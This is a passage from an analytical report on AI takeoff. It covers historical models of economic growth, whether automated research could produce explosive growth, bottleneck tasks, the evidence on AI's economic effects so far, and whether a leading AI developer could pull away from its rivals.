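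*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a curve to the data that starts much more slowly than Hanson's next stage. The doubling that began in 2019 takes about nine years, and the next four take about six, four, three and two years. Doublings don't shorten to weeks until the final months before 2047.

In Roodman's model, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, a figure that could be correct only if the model were exactly right. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but thinks the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might accelerate enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one of Roodman's simulations, output takes off, uses up natural resources and falls to zero.

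### Why the acceleration stopped

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar forecast by fitting a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. On that curve, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They meant the curve seriously, though the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the curve gave fairly accurate forecasts for about three decades and began to fail around 1993. The predicted date has just passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

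The second of Kremer's steps failed. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as people in richer countries, and then in most others, chose to have fewer children. Average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Extra output now mostly makes people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer produces a matching rise in the number of potential inventors.

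This also explains why growth hasn't collapsed. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, and argues that falling birth rates can reconcile this with the earlier acceleration. In Charles Jones's model of research, steady population growth produces steady economic growth once extra output no longer leads to extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* draws the same conclusion, and adds that growth could accelerate again if extra output began to lead to extra people, as it once did.

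In Kremer's farming economy, a 10 percent rise in output feeds 10 percent more people, who have 10 percent more ideas. In a modern economy, the same rise makes the existing population 10 percent richer. If AI could do everything that workers and researchers do, investors could spend the extra output on chips and run 10 percent more AI workers, who could produce the extra ideas. The number of AI workers would depend on investment instead of births, and they would not need twenty years to grow up.

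The historical curve applies to the future only if something restores the old relationship between output and growth. Roodman's model assumes that this relationship still holds, and its data contain no information about when AI might restore it, so the date of 2047 is not a forecast of when AI will transform the economy. AI workers would also have to replace people across most of the economy, or the remaining human work could limit growth.

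### Has growth ever sped up abruptly?

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Smooth hyperbolic growth meets this condition unless each doubling takes more than 4 times as long as the next, which requires a B above 2. The ratio is about 1.5 with Roodman's B of 0.55, and 2 in Kremer's model. Hanson's next stage would not count as slow even if it arrived as gradually as industry did, because output would not quite double in the four years before the first one-year doubling began.

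AI Impacts found two apparent failures of the test, one before 4000 BC and one in the thousand years after that date. Both come from the early history of farming, and the Industrial Revolution is not one of them. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, following a decline, but this doesn't count as a failure because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to AD 1200.

The start of farming is thus a possible precedent for a fast takeoff, while the more recent and better documented acceleration would count as slow. In a debate over the historical data, Christiano suggested that early farmers' output could have been too small a share of the world total to notice until it had grown large, as he expects of AI output. But he thought AI was unlikely to cause a fast takeoff in this way.

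Both farming cases are uncertain. For the earlier one, AI Impacts had to infer that there had been no previous doubling in 24,000 years, because growth was so slow that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The later one depends on estimates that the population rose from 7 million to 14 million in a thousand years. If it started at 9 million instead, output probably didn't double in that millennium.

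### Poor data and rival curves

An error of that size would not be unusual. One widely used database gives world population an uncertainty of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Historians' estimates usually agree to within about 30 percent, but mainly because historians copy and adjust one another's figures. Output is even harder to estimate than population, and for 10,000 BC Roodman multiplies 4 million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year.

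Roodman checked whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all the figures, the oldest ones most, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that errors in the same direction matter little. The check doesn't cover cases where some figures are too high and their neighbours too low, which could create or hide a change in the growth rate.

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* led to a long debate with Christiano and Roodman. Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of −0.2 to 0.5, so it was not clearly above zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. Christiano replied that output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, output would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but Roodman's figures imply a rise of only about 50-fold.

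The data are too uncertain for that to be decisive. Christiano conceded that if output had only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation would give about 100-fold, which is not far from the estimate. For that to be true, the figure for AD 1 would have to be wrong by about half, which is well within its margin of error. Growth did speed up between 1500 and 1800, but Garfinkel points out that this was partly because potatoes and maize reached Europe, Asia and Africa from the Americas, which could happen only once.

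The predicted date of infinite output also depends heavily on which years of data are used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts it between 1700 and 2000 using growth from AD 1 to 500, around 2100 using the next five centuries, and in the late twentieth century using 1300 to 1950. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data up to 2000, and adding 19 more years of data pushed it back 16 years, to 2047. Because his date has moved back almost as fast as time has passed, it is a poor guide to timing.

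Roodman found a deeper problem with the smooth curve, which is that actual output doesn't fall randomly above and below the model's predictions, as it should if the curve were right. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than earlier data implied, and since 1990 it has been persistently lower. In the debate with Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may be better described as a series of separate accelerations, as in Hanson's account, but noted that if such stages kept arriving, each much faster than the last, they too would lead to a singularity.

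Other economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains one point a year, the first doubling takes 100 years and the second takes 200. But a constant yearly gain doesn't fit all of history either. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

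Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that the choice between a smooth curve and separate stages matters little, because extrapolating either one leads to a dramatic acceleration this century. But extrapolation is the weakest part of both accounts. The stages account assumes that a third transition will resemble the previous two, and the smooth-curve account assumes that a feedback loop which broke decades ago still works. Christiano's summary of what history implies about another acceleration soon was "maybe, maybe not", and the evidence supports little more than that. The growth rate has risen more than fiftyfold at least twice, so growth of a few percent a year is not a law of nature. But we can't infer from this history whether the next doubling will take weeks, nine years or longer than the last. That depends on whether AI can replace the missing people, which we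 have to judge from what AI can do and how a modern economy would use it.

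## Would automated research make economic growth explosive?

AI can raise economic output by doing the work that produces goods and services, or by doing research that makes production more efficient. In standard growth models, machines that could do all production work would speed up growth enormously even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might speed up growth far less than that or far more, depending mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

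"Explosive growth" has two meanings. Forecasters usually mean growth about ten times faster than today's, which *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets at 30 percent a year. Theorists mean growth whose rate keeps rising. Steady growth of 40 percent a year meets only the forecasters' definition. Growth that has risen from 2 to 3 percent over fifty years, and will keep rising, meets the theorists' definition but not yet the forecasters'.

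### Machines that build more machines

Investment normally has diminishing returns because the number of workers doesn't grow with the number of machines. If a third of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings and two-thirds to workers, the usual formula implies that doubling the machines and buildings raises output by only 26 percent. If machines could do everything workers do, doubling the machines would double output, and the extra output could pay for the next doubling.

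*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that this is enough for rapid exponential growth without any new technology, unless people invest very little or the machines are slow to reproduce. If the machines also improve, the number of robots might double in the first year, triple in the second, and so on.

Limited land and raw materials could keep growth from accelerating indefinitely. When Trammell and Korinek add a fixed supply of natural resources to the model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that investment can't increase. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. After full automation, only natural resources would remain. If their share is 5 percent, the same technological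 progress gives steady growth of 20 percent a year, about 13 times the rate before automation.

How fast AI workers could multiply depends on how much each one costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI could use that computing power as efficiently as a brain does, and the economy invested 20 percent of its output, their formula gives growth of about 30 percent a year with no improvement in chips or anything else. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much, growth would be only 6 percent. If each worker needed $15,000 of computing power plus a $100,000 robot, growth would be about 7 percent.

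The formula also ignores wear and obsolescence. If equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, the economy would have to invest about 40 percent of its output to grow 30 percent a year. But computing becomes about ten times cheaper every eight years at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, so an AI worker that is too expensive at first may soon become affordable. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make even expensive robots worth building.

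### Automating research alone

If people still do all production work, automated research can raise output only by improving technology. Across the American economy, research effort has to double about three times for technology to double once. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore about a third, much lower than most estimates for AI.

Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating all research would then raise the long-run rate of technological progress by only half, for example from 1 to 1.5 percent a year. With better technology, the economy can afford more automated researchers, but a 1 percent improvement leads to a further improvement of only a third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5 percent.

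Progress could be much faster for a while. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of research could have permanent effects if the researchers worked out how to automate production.

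The returns might also be higher for AI researchers than for people. As human research has expanded, it has drawn in less able researchers, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r would be about three-fifths without this decline in ability. Laboratories could also build larger AI researchers, not just more of them, and a larger system might consider combinations of ideas that no one person can hold in mind. In some fields, such as chip technology, r is already far above the average.

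Other models predict little or no acceleration. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra researchers help only up to a point. Companies might also invest less in research. They pay for innovation because they expect to profit before a rival overtakes them, and if AI let rivals do that within weeks, there would be little profit to earn. In some models, this drop in investment keeps growth from rising at all, although governments could still fund research that companies no longer found profitable.

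### The condition for an explosion

Automation is unlikely to stay confined to either research or production, and a little of each can matter more than a lot of one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which AI does some of the work in production and in three kinds of research. They find that the growth rate keeps rising if:

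fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

The symbols mean:

- fY, fS, fH and fA are the shares of workers' tasks that AI has taken over in producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research into all other technology (A).
- βS, βH and βA measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each kind of research. Each β is 1/r for its field, so a low β means high returns.
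- α is the share of income that goes to capital, such as machines and buildings. Labour's share is 1−α, which is two-thirds in the calculations below.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. That amount is the efficiency of the software, multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys, multiplied by the dollars spent on chips. The extra labour affects all three:

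1. AI working on software makes it fS/βS percent more efficient.
2. AI working on hardware raises the computing power per dollar by fH/βH percent.
3. AI working in production raises output by fY percent, once investment has caught up, and spending on chips rises with it.
4. AI working on other technology raises output by fA/((1−α)βA) percent. The improvement in technology itself is only fA/βA percent, but dividing by 1−α allows for the extra machines and buildings that it pays for.

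A 1 percent gain in AI labour therefore leads to a further percentage gain equal to the sum. If the sum is above 1, each gain leads to a bigger one. The software and hardware terms form a technological feedback loop. The terms for production and other technology form an economic loop, in which extra output pays for more chips. In the one-sector equation for AI research, the outcome depends on a single r, but here a weak loop in one sector can add to a strong one in another.

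Davidson and colleagues use historical data to set βS at 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. With these values, automating 1 percent of hardware research counts five times as much toward the threshold as automating 1 percent of software research or production, and about ten times as much as automating 1 percent of other research. The table gives the share of tasks AI must automate to reach the threshold.

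| Where AI takes over tasks | Calculation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 1 / (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) | 13 percent |
| Software and hardware research only | 1 / (1 + 5) | 17 percent |
| Hardware research only | 1 / 5 | 20 percent |
| Software research only | 1 / 1 | 100 percent |

On these figures, fully automating software research would bring the sum exactly to 1, the threshold for explosive growth, and any automation elsewhere would push it over. By Anthropic's count, AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026. If the same were true of all software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and AI would have to take over about 11 percent of tasks everywhere else to reach 1.

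The 13 percent figure depends heavily on the hardware value, βH, which comes from decades of rapid progress in chips. That progress may slow as chips approach physical limits. If hardware research had only the same returns as software research, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise to 29 percent.

Automation can greatly raise growth before it reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. At that level the sum is about 0.6, so a 1 percent gain in AI labour leads to further gains of 0.6 percent, 0.36 percent and so on, totalling 2.5 percent. At 12 percent automation, the same initial gain grows to about 10 percent in total, so the last few percentage points of automation before the threshold matter far more than the first few.

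### A singularity in six years?

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and output reaches infinity within six years. The sum in the condition is then 1.32, with 1 from software research, 0.25 from hardware research, 0.05 from production and 0.02 from other research. Most of the excess over the threshold therefore comes from automating 5 percent of hardware research.

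The result is sensitive to the returns in software. Forethought's best guess for r with a fixed stock of chips was from 0.5 to 2. At 0.5, the sum would be 0.82 and growth would not explode. But automating about 8 percent of the other sectors instead of 5 would bring the sum back to 1, so the economic and hardware loops can make up for a fairly weak software loop.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast explosion. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues warn that output might take many decades to head towards infinity if the economy is only just past the threshold. They describe the six-year figure as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

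It also rests on the generous assumption that enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. The basic model builds this in by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1. Without that assumption, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less to output, and growth could trail off.

### Tasks that hold back the total

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that if every product needs some work that machines can't do, that work can limit growth even when automation is almost complete. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

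Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

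Even with weak links, automation has contributed around half of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. But once a task is very cheap, reducing its cost further adds little to growth.

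A simple example shows how strong a bottleneck can be and what removes it. Suppose every product needs ten tasks in equal amounts, and no task can replace another. At first, people do all ten. When AI takes over a task, it does as much as anyone needs at almost no cost, and the workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks left to people | Output | Growth in the year, if AI takes over one task a year | Yearly growth, if AI takes over one task a decade |
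|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | | |
| 9 | 1.11 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 13% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 1.43 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.67 | 17% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 33% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 7.2% |

Automating half the tasks only doubles output, which supports Jones's view that large gains come only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. If AI could never do one of the ten tasks, output could never exceed ten times its starting level, however good AI became at the other nine.

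But the bottleneck shrinks as people concentrate on fewer tasks, so growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. AI would have to take over about 23 percent of the remaining tasks every year to keep this economy growing at 30 percent a year, but only 2 percent of them to keep it growing at 2 percent. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The two groups therefore disagree more about how soon AI will be able to do the tasks that are hardest to automate than about whether bottlenecks exist.

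The example understates the gain in output because real products can often be made with more of one input and less of another. But it also assumes, too optimistically, that workers can change jobs instantly. If none could move, output in the example wouldn't rise at all until AI had taken over every task.

### How serious are the objections?

Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent growth of 30 percent a year, assuming AI could do most or all of the work people do.

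| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation restricts how people train or use AI | 10 to 33 percent |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10 to 33 percent |
| Automation happens too slowly | 10 to 33 percent |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10 to 33 percent |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10 to 33 percent |
| Research is harder than expected | 1 to 10 percent |
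| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1 to 10 percent |
| Earlier technologies never accelerated growth | 1 to 10 percent |
| Physical laws limit output | 1 to 10 percent |

They conclude that if AI reaches that level of ability, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent. Ege Erdil, one of the two, also doubts that software research alone will soon lead to an intelligence explosion. These views are compatible, because chips, robots and investment could make growth explosive decades later.

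If the nine objections were independent, these ranges would imply only a 9 to 57 percent chance that all of them fail. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if large numbers of very intelligent AIs turn out to be good at getting around obstacles in general, most of the objections weaken at once. This is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities, but the individual ranges and the overall figure are still judgments.

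Automation might be slow because human work is so varied. Office tasks might need much less computing power and data than plumbing or nursing, so decades could pass between the first large economic effects and full automation. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12 percent a year. It would average 30 percent or more only if the same rise took 35 years or less. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take about 30 to 40 years, which is close to that threshold. But growth could pass 30 percent near the end of a much longer transition, because automating the last tasks would bring the largest gains, as in the ten-task example.

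Slow adoption or regulation can also keep people doing work that AI could do as well and as cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count only the work that AI actually does in the explosion condition.

Regulation could keep whole sectors from automating. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the money and military power at stake would tempt governments to relax such rules. They point out that between the 1780s and 1840s, Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. This suggests that restrictions wouldn't keep AI from spreading between countries, but it is weak evidence about whether governments could limit AI's use at home, because smuggling a machine abroad is easier than running an unlicensed hospital.

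Natural resources leave a lot of room for growth, but not unlimited room. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that the built-up area could grow about a hundredfold. If output needed land in proportion, it could still grow explosively, but at 30 percent a year it would reach the hundredfold limit in less than 18 years. In their model, growth can explode as long as inputs that investment can increase account for at least 68 percent of what production depends on. Natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income, so the economy easily meets this condition, though their share could rise if they became scarce.

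Equipment may be a tighter limit in the short run, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build. The best precedent for rapid building is China, whose economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and has occasionally reached 15 percent. Even 15 percent is only half the rate that explosive growth requires, and China was partly copying technology that existed elsewhere.

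Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI researchers may also need information that only real economic activity can produce, such as what workers learn on the job. If thinking can't replace this information, even a huge number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy. That would weaken the technological loop more than the economic one. Cunningham and colleagues note that a growing economy generates more data and more money for chips, both of which could improve AI even without better algorithms.

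Some human work may survive because people want other people to do it. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such work makes up 5 to 10 percent of current tasks. Even if the share were 10 percent, and other goods were poor substitutes for this work, they calculate that automating everything else could raise output about 32-fold, which is roughly 13 years of growth at 30 percent a year. If the share were 25 percent, output could still rise eightfold.

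These gains would happen only once, and the calculation assumes that AI does an almost unlimited amount of every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI increased the amount of work on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. Much of the rise in output would therefore have to wait for new chips.

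Statistics might also understate growth, for example if AI provided free services that people used to pay for. Past errors of this kind have been small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth, which averaged about 2.5 percent between 1995 and 2014. If the statistics did miss an explosion, that would not be a reason to expect the world to change slowly.

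### AI's effect on the economy so far

So far, AI's clearest effect on output has come from building it. In 2025, investment in data centres and other AI equipment raised American demand substantially. It added less to GDP, because companies import much of the hardware and GDP excludes imports.

A calculation by the economist Jason Furman suggests a much larger effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports his finding that American growth in early 2025 was only 0.1 percent a year excluding investment in data centres and information technology. This doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without that investment, since some of the money and workers would have gone to other projects. The calculation also doesn't measure how much useful work AI does once the data centres are running.

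Productivity figures measure that more directly, but they are hard to interpret. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that American output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent over the year to early 2026. Productivity adjusted for the amount of equipment and how hard companies work their staff and machines rose by only 0.07 percent over the same period, which shows almost no sign of a gain from AI.

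Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies a slight fall in employment and nothing close to explosive growth.

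Trammell and Korinek looked for early signs that machines were replacing labour across the economy. They updated a set of tests by the economist William Nordhaus to 2025 and found that growth wasn't rising, information technology wasn't rapidly becoming a larger share of all capital, and any increase in capital's share of income was modest and had other plausible causes.

Recent growth forecasts vary widely. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti project that AI will make output 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The 4 percent gain would add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth each year. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent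 by then, largely because of a belief that automation will happen sooner than Jones considers possible.

Economists are taking the possibility more seriously. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging economists and policymakers to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". The statement doesn't include a forecast of economic growth.

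The small effects so far are only weak evidence against much faster growth later, because the optimistic and pessimistic models both predict them. In the ten-task example, if AI takes over one task a decade, growth after thirty years is still only 1.3 percent a year, even though full automation would eventually remove the limit that human labour sets on output. In the explosion condition, too, automation has little effect until the sum approaches 1. Trammell and Korinek add that if automated research sets off the explosion, there may be almost no sign of it in economic data beforehand. For the same reason, the data can't yet support the prediction of an explosion.

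The economic feedback loop may start inside AI companies long before it appears in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and that better models help the companies pay for more chips and data. But most of the money still comes from investors, so for now the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

Current data on adoption give reason to expect a long delay before AI's capabilities raise economic output, at least while people still decide where to use AI. AI already writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, yet most executives see no effect on their own firms.

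## Would the leading developer pull away from its rivals?

A short lead in time can be a large lead in capability if progress is fast. If capability doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, which makes the developer 64 times as capable.

The factor of 64 comes from assuming that capability doubled every month for six months. If progress were accelerating, the early doublings would have taken longer, so the gap would be smaller. The table shows how much smaller for two developers on the same curve, one six months behind the other. It uses the first worked case of the standard model (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4), in which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before.

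| Time the leader's next doubling takes | Leader's advantage if the pace had been constant | Leader's advantage on the accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 18 times |

The leader stays six months ahead, but the gap in efficiency keeps widening. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds behind is still three seconds behind at the top. Ord counts the widening gap among the dangers of AI that improves AI, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

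When progress slows down, a lead of the same length gives a smaller advantage. In the second worked case (β = 0.8), a six-month lead gives the leader 43 percent more efficiency at the start but only about 10 percent more after ten doublings.

If progress accelerates for everyone, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even while its rivals stay the same amount of time behind. Whether that time gap also changes depends on what the leader has that its rivals can't get.

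### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA), a position strong enough to dominate all others. Kokotajlo reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology was probably enough for that during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and Kokotajlo thought the front-runner's lead was more likely to grow than to shrink.

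The review, written in January 2021, withdraws the last step. Kokotajlo had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If public research then speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to keep 3,000 ideas to itself.

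So whether the leader holds its lead depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the gap in time stays fixed, as with the two cars. If the leader makes 10 percent of its discoveries in-house and takes 90 percent from public research, Kokotajlo compares the situation to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. For such a project, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

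One commenter thought the correction changed only the size of the lead required. Kokotajlo disagreed, and said it led to something close to the opposite conclusion when many projects share in the takeoff. Another commenter asked whether dominance wouldn't depend on the lead in ideas anyway. Kokotajlo answered only "maybe", and admitted that the model was crude. If dominance depends on how much more the leader can do than its rivals, the leader may still dominate even as its lead in time shrinks.

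In his reply to the original essay, Christiano agreed that a major world power could get so far ahead, and over ever shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could. A company that hoards its technology gives up the kind of revenue that its rivals are reinvesting. Investors can support it for a few years, but in a very fast-growing economy, the people who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be too poor to do so two years later. AI companies can avoid part of this problem by selling access to a model without revealing how they made it.

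### What lengthens or shortens a lead

The table combines factors from *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* and Kokotajlo's review with a few others that matter for today's developers.

| Factor | Effect on the lead in time | Effect of a faster takeoff on this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Using one's own AI for research | Lengthens it, if that AI is better than the AI rivals can use | Stronger, because AI does more of the research |
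| A larger computing budget | Lengthens it | Stronger, because rivals have no time to build data centres |
| Secrecy | Lengthens it | Stronger, because a new method is worth more in the developer's own research than on the market |
| High fixed costs | Lengthen it by keeping newcomers out | Unclear, because old capabilities get cheap quickly but the frontier may not |
| Imitation and published research | Shorten it | Weaker, if people have to understand a method before they can copy it |
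| Staff moving to rivals | Shortens it | Weaker, because what they know goes out of date sooner |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Shortens it | Weaker, if leaders hold back their best models |
| Trade in components | Shortens it | Weaker, if leaders gain more by keeping components to themselves |
| Progress that everyone can use | Shortens it | Stronger |

Most rows of the table favour the leader in a fast takeoff. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a general reason: a fast takeoff would speed up AI research more than it speeds up human society, and catching up depends partly on slow human activities such as hiring, negotiating and spying. Kokotajlo used the same reasoning to explain why nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Spies and imitators had decades to steal from a whole economy then, but in an AI takeoff they might have only a few years or months to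 get secrets out of one company. After finding the mistake in the argument, Kokotajlo still expected this difference in speed to help a leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of faster public progress.

Suppose that, in the standard model, two developers start level and AI does all the research, but one developer has twice as many chips. In the first worked case, the larger developer progresses about 1.5 times as fast at any given level of efficiency (2^0.6). It completes ten doublings in about 46 months, while its rival takes 70, which gives it a two-year lead. The first doubling adds about four months to the lead and the tenth only about one. The calculation leaves out every factor in the table that shortens a lead, so it shows how strong those factors would have to be to keep the two developers level.

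Theft could undo a lead much faster than imitation. Stolen code may be of little use for months if the thieves' engineers have to learn how it works, and in a fast takeoff that could be too long. But if they also stole the weights of an AI able to do research, they could run it immediately on as many chips as they had, and it could explain the code to them.

Leaders can also act against their rivals directly. Kokotajlo mentions lobbying for regulations that keep competitors out, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* mentions absorbing or eliminating laggards, which it describes as more likely in a race.

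### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about trade in AI components. Hanson expected AI to improve as economies do, through many separate innovations that their inventors sell, share or fail to keep secret. On this view, a project that cut itself off would fall behind, because most of the improvements it needed would come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to make most of its own improvements. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could exchange much of what they had learned. If they couldn't, trade wouldn't keep rivals level.

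The history of deep learning supports Hanson on the first point. Google's researchers published the transformer, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. Yudkowsky was partly right about the second, since a developer can't take a skill out of one large network and insert it into another with a different structure. But rivals can transfer skills indirectly, for example by training a model on a stronger model's answers, which works whatever the stronger model's structure.

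Both sides' expectations depend on how much of its progress a leader makes for itself, the same quantity that undid Kokotajlo's argument. That share may now be rising, because AI does a growing part of Anthropic's research and the company keeps many of the details secret. If developers come to do most of their research with AI that only they can use, Yudkowsky's picture will be more accurate than it was when progress came from published papers.

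Even if AI speeds up AI research, one project would not necessarily pull away from its rivals. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a note on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky's colleagues, interprets Christiano as arguing that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can automate their own research almost as well. A project that is already ahead can use its better AI labour to widen its lead, but developers that start automating research close together will have roughly equal AI labour. The exception is a jump that only one project makes, which would put it well ahead at the start.

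### How leads have behaved

Leads among the top developers have recently been very short. When Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within about a week. Fable 5.2 may still have been ahead in abilities that the index measures poorly, since it did much better on Epoch AI's own everyday work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six months to a year (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

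Open-weight models give a firmer measure of how far a leader can get ahead of everyone else, because anyone can download them, and any rival with the equipment to run them has at least their capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

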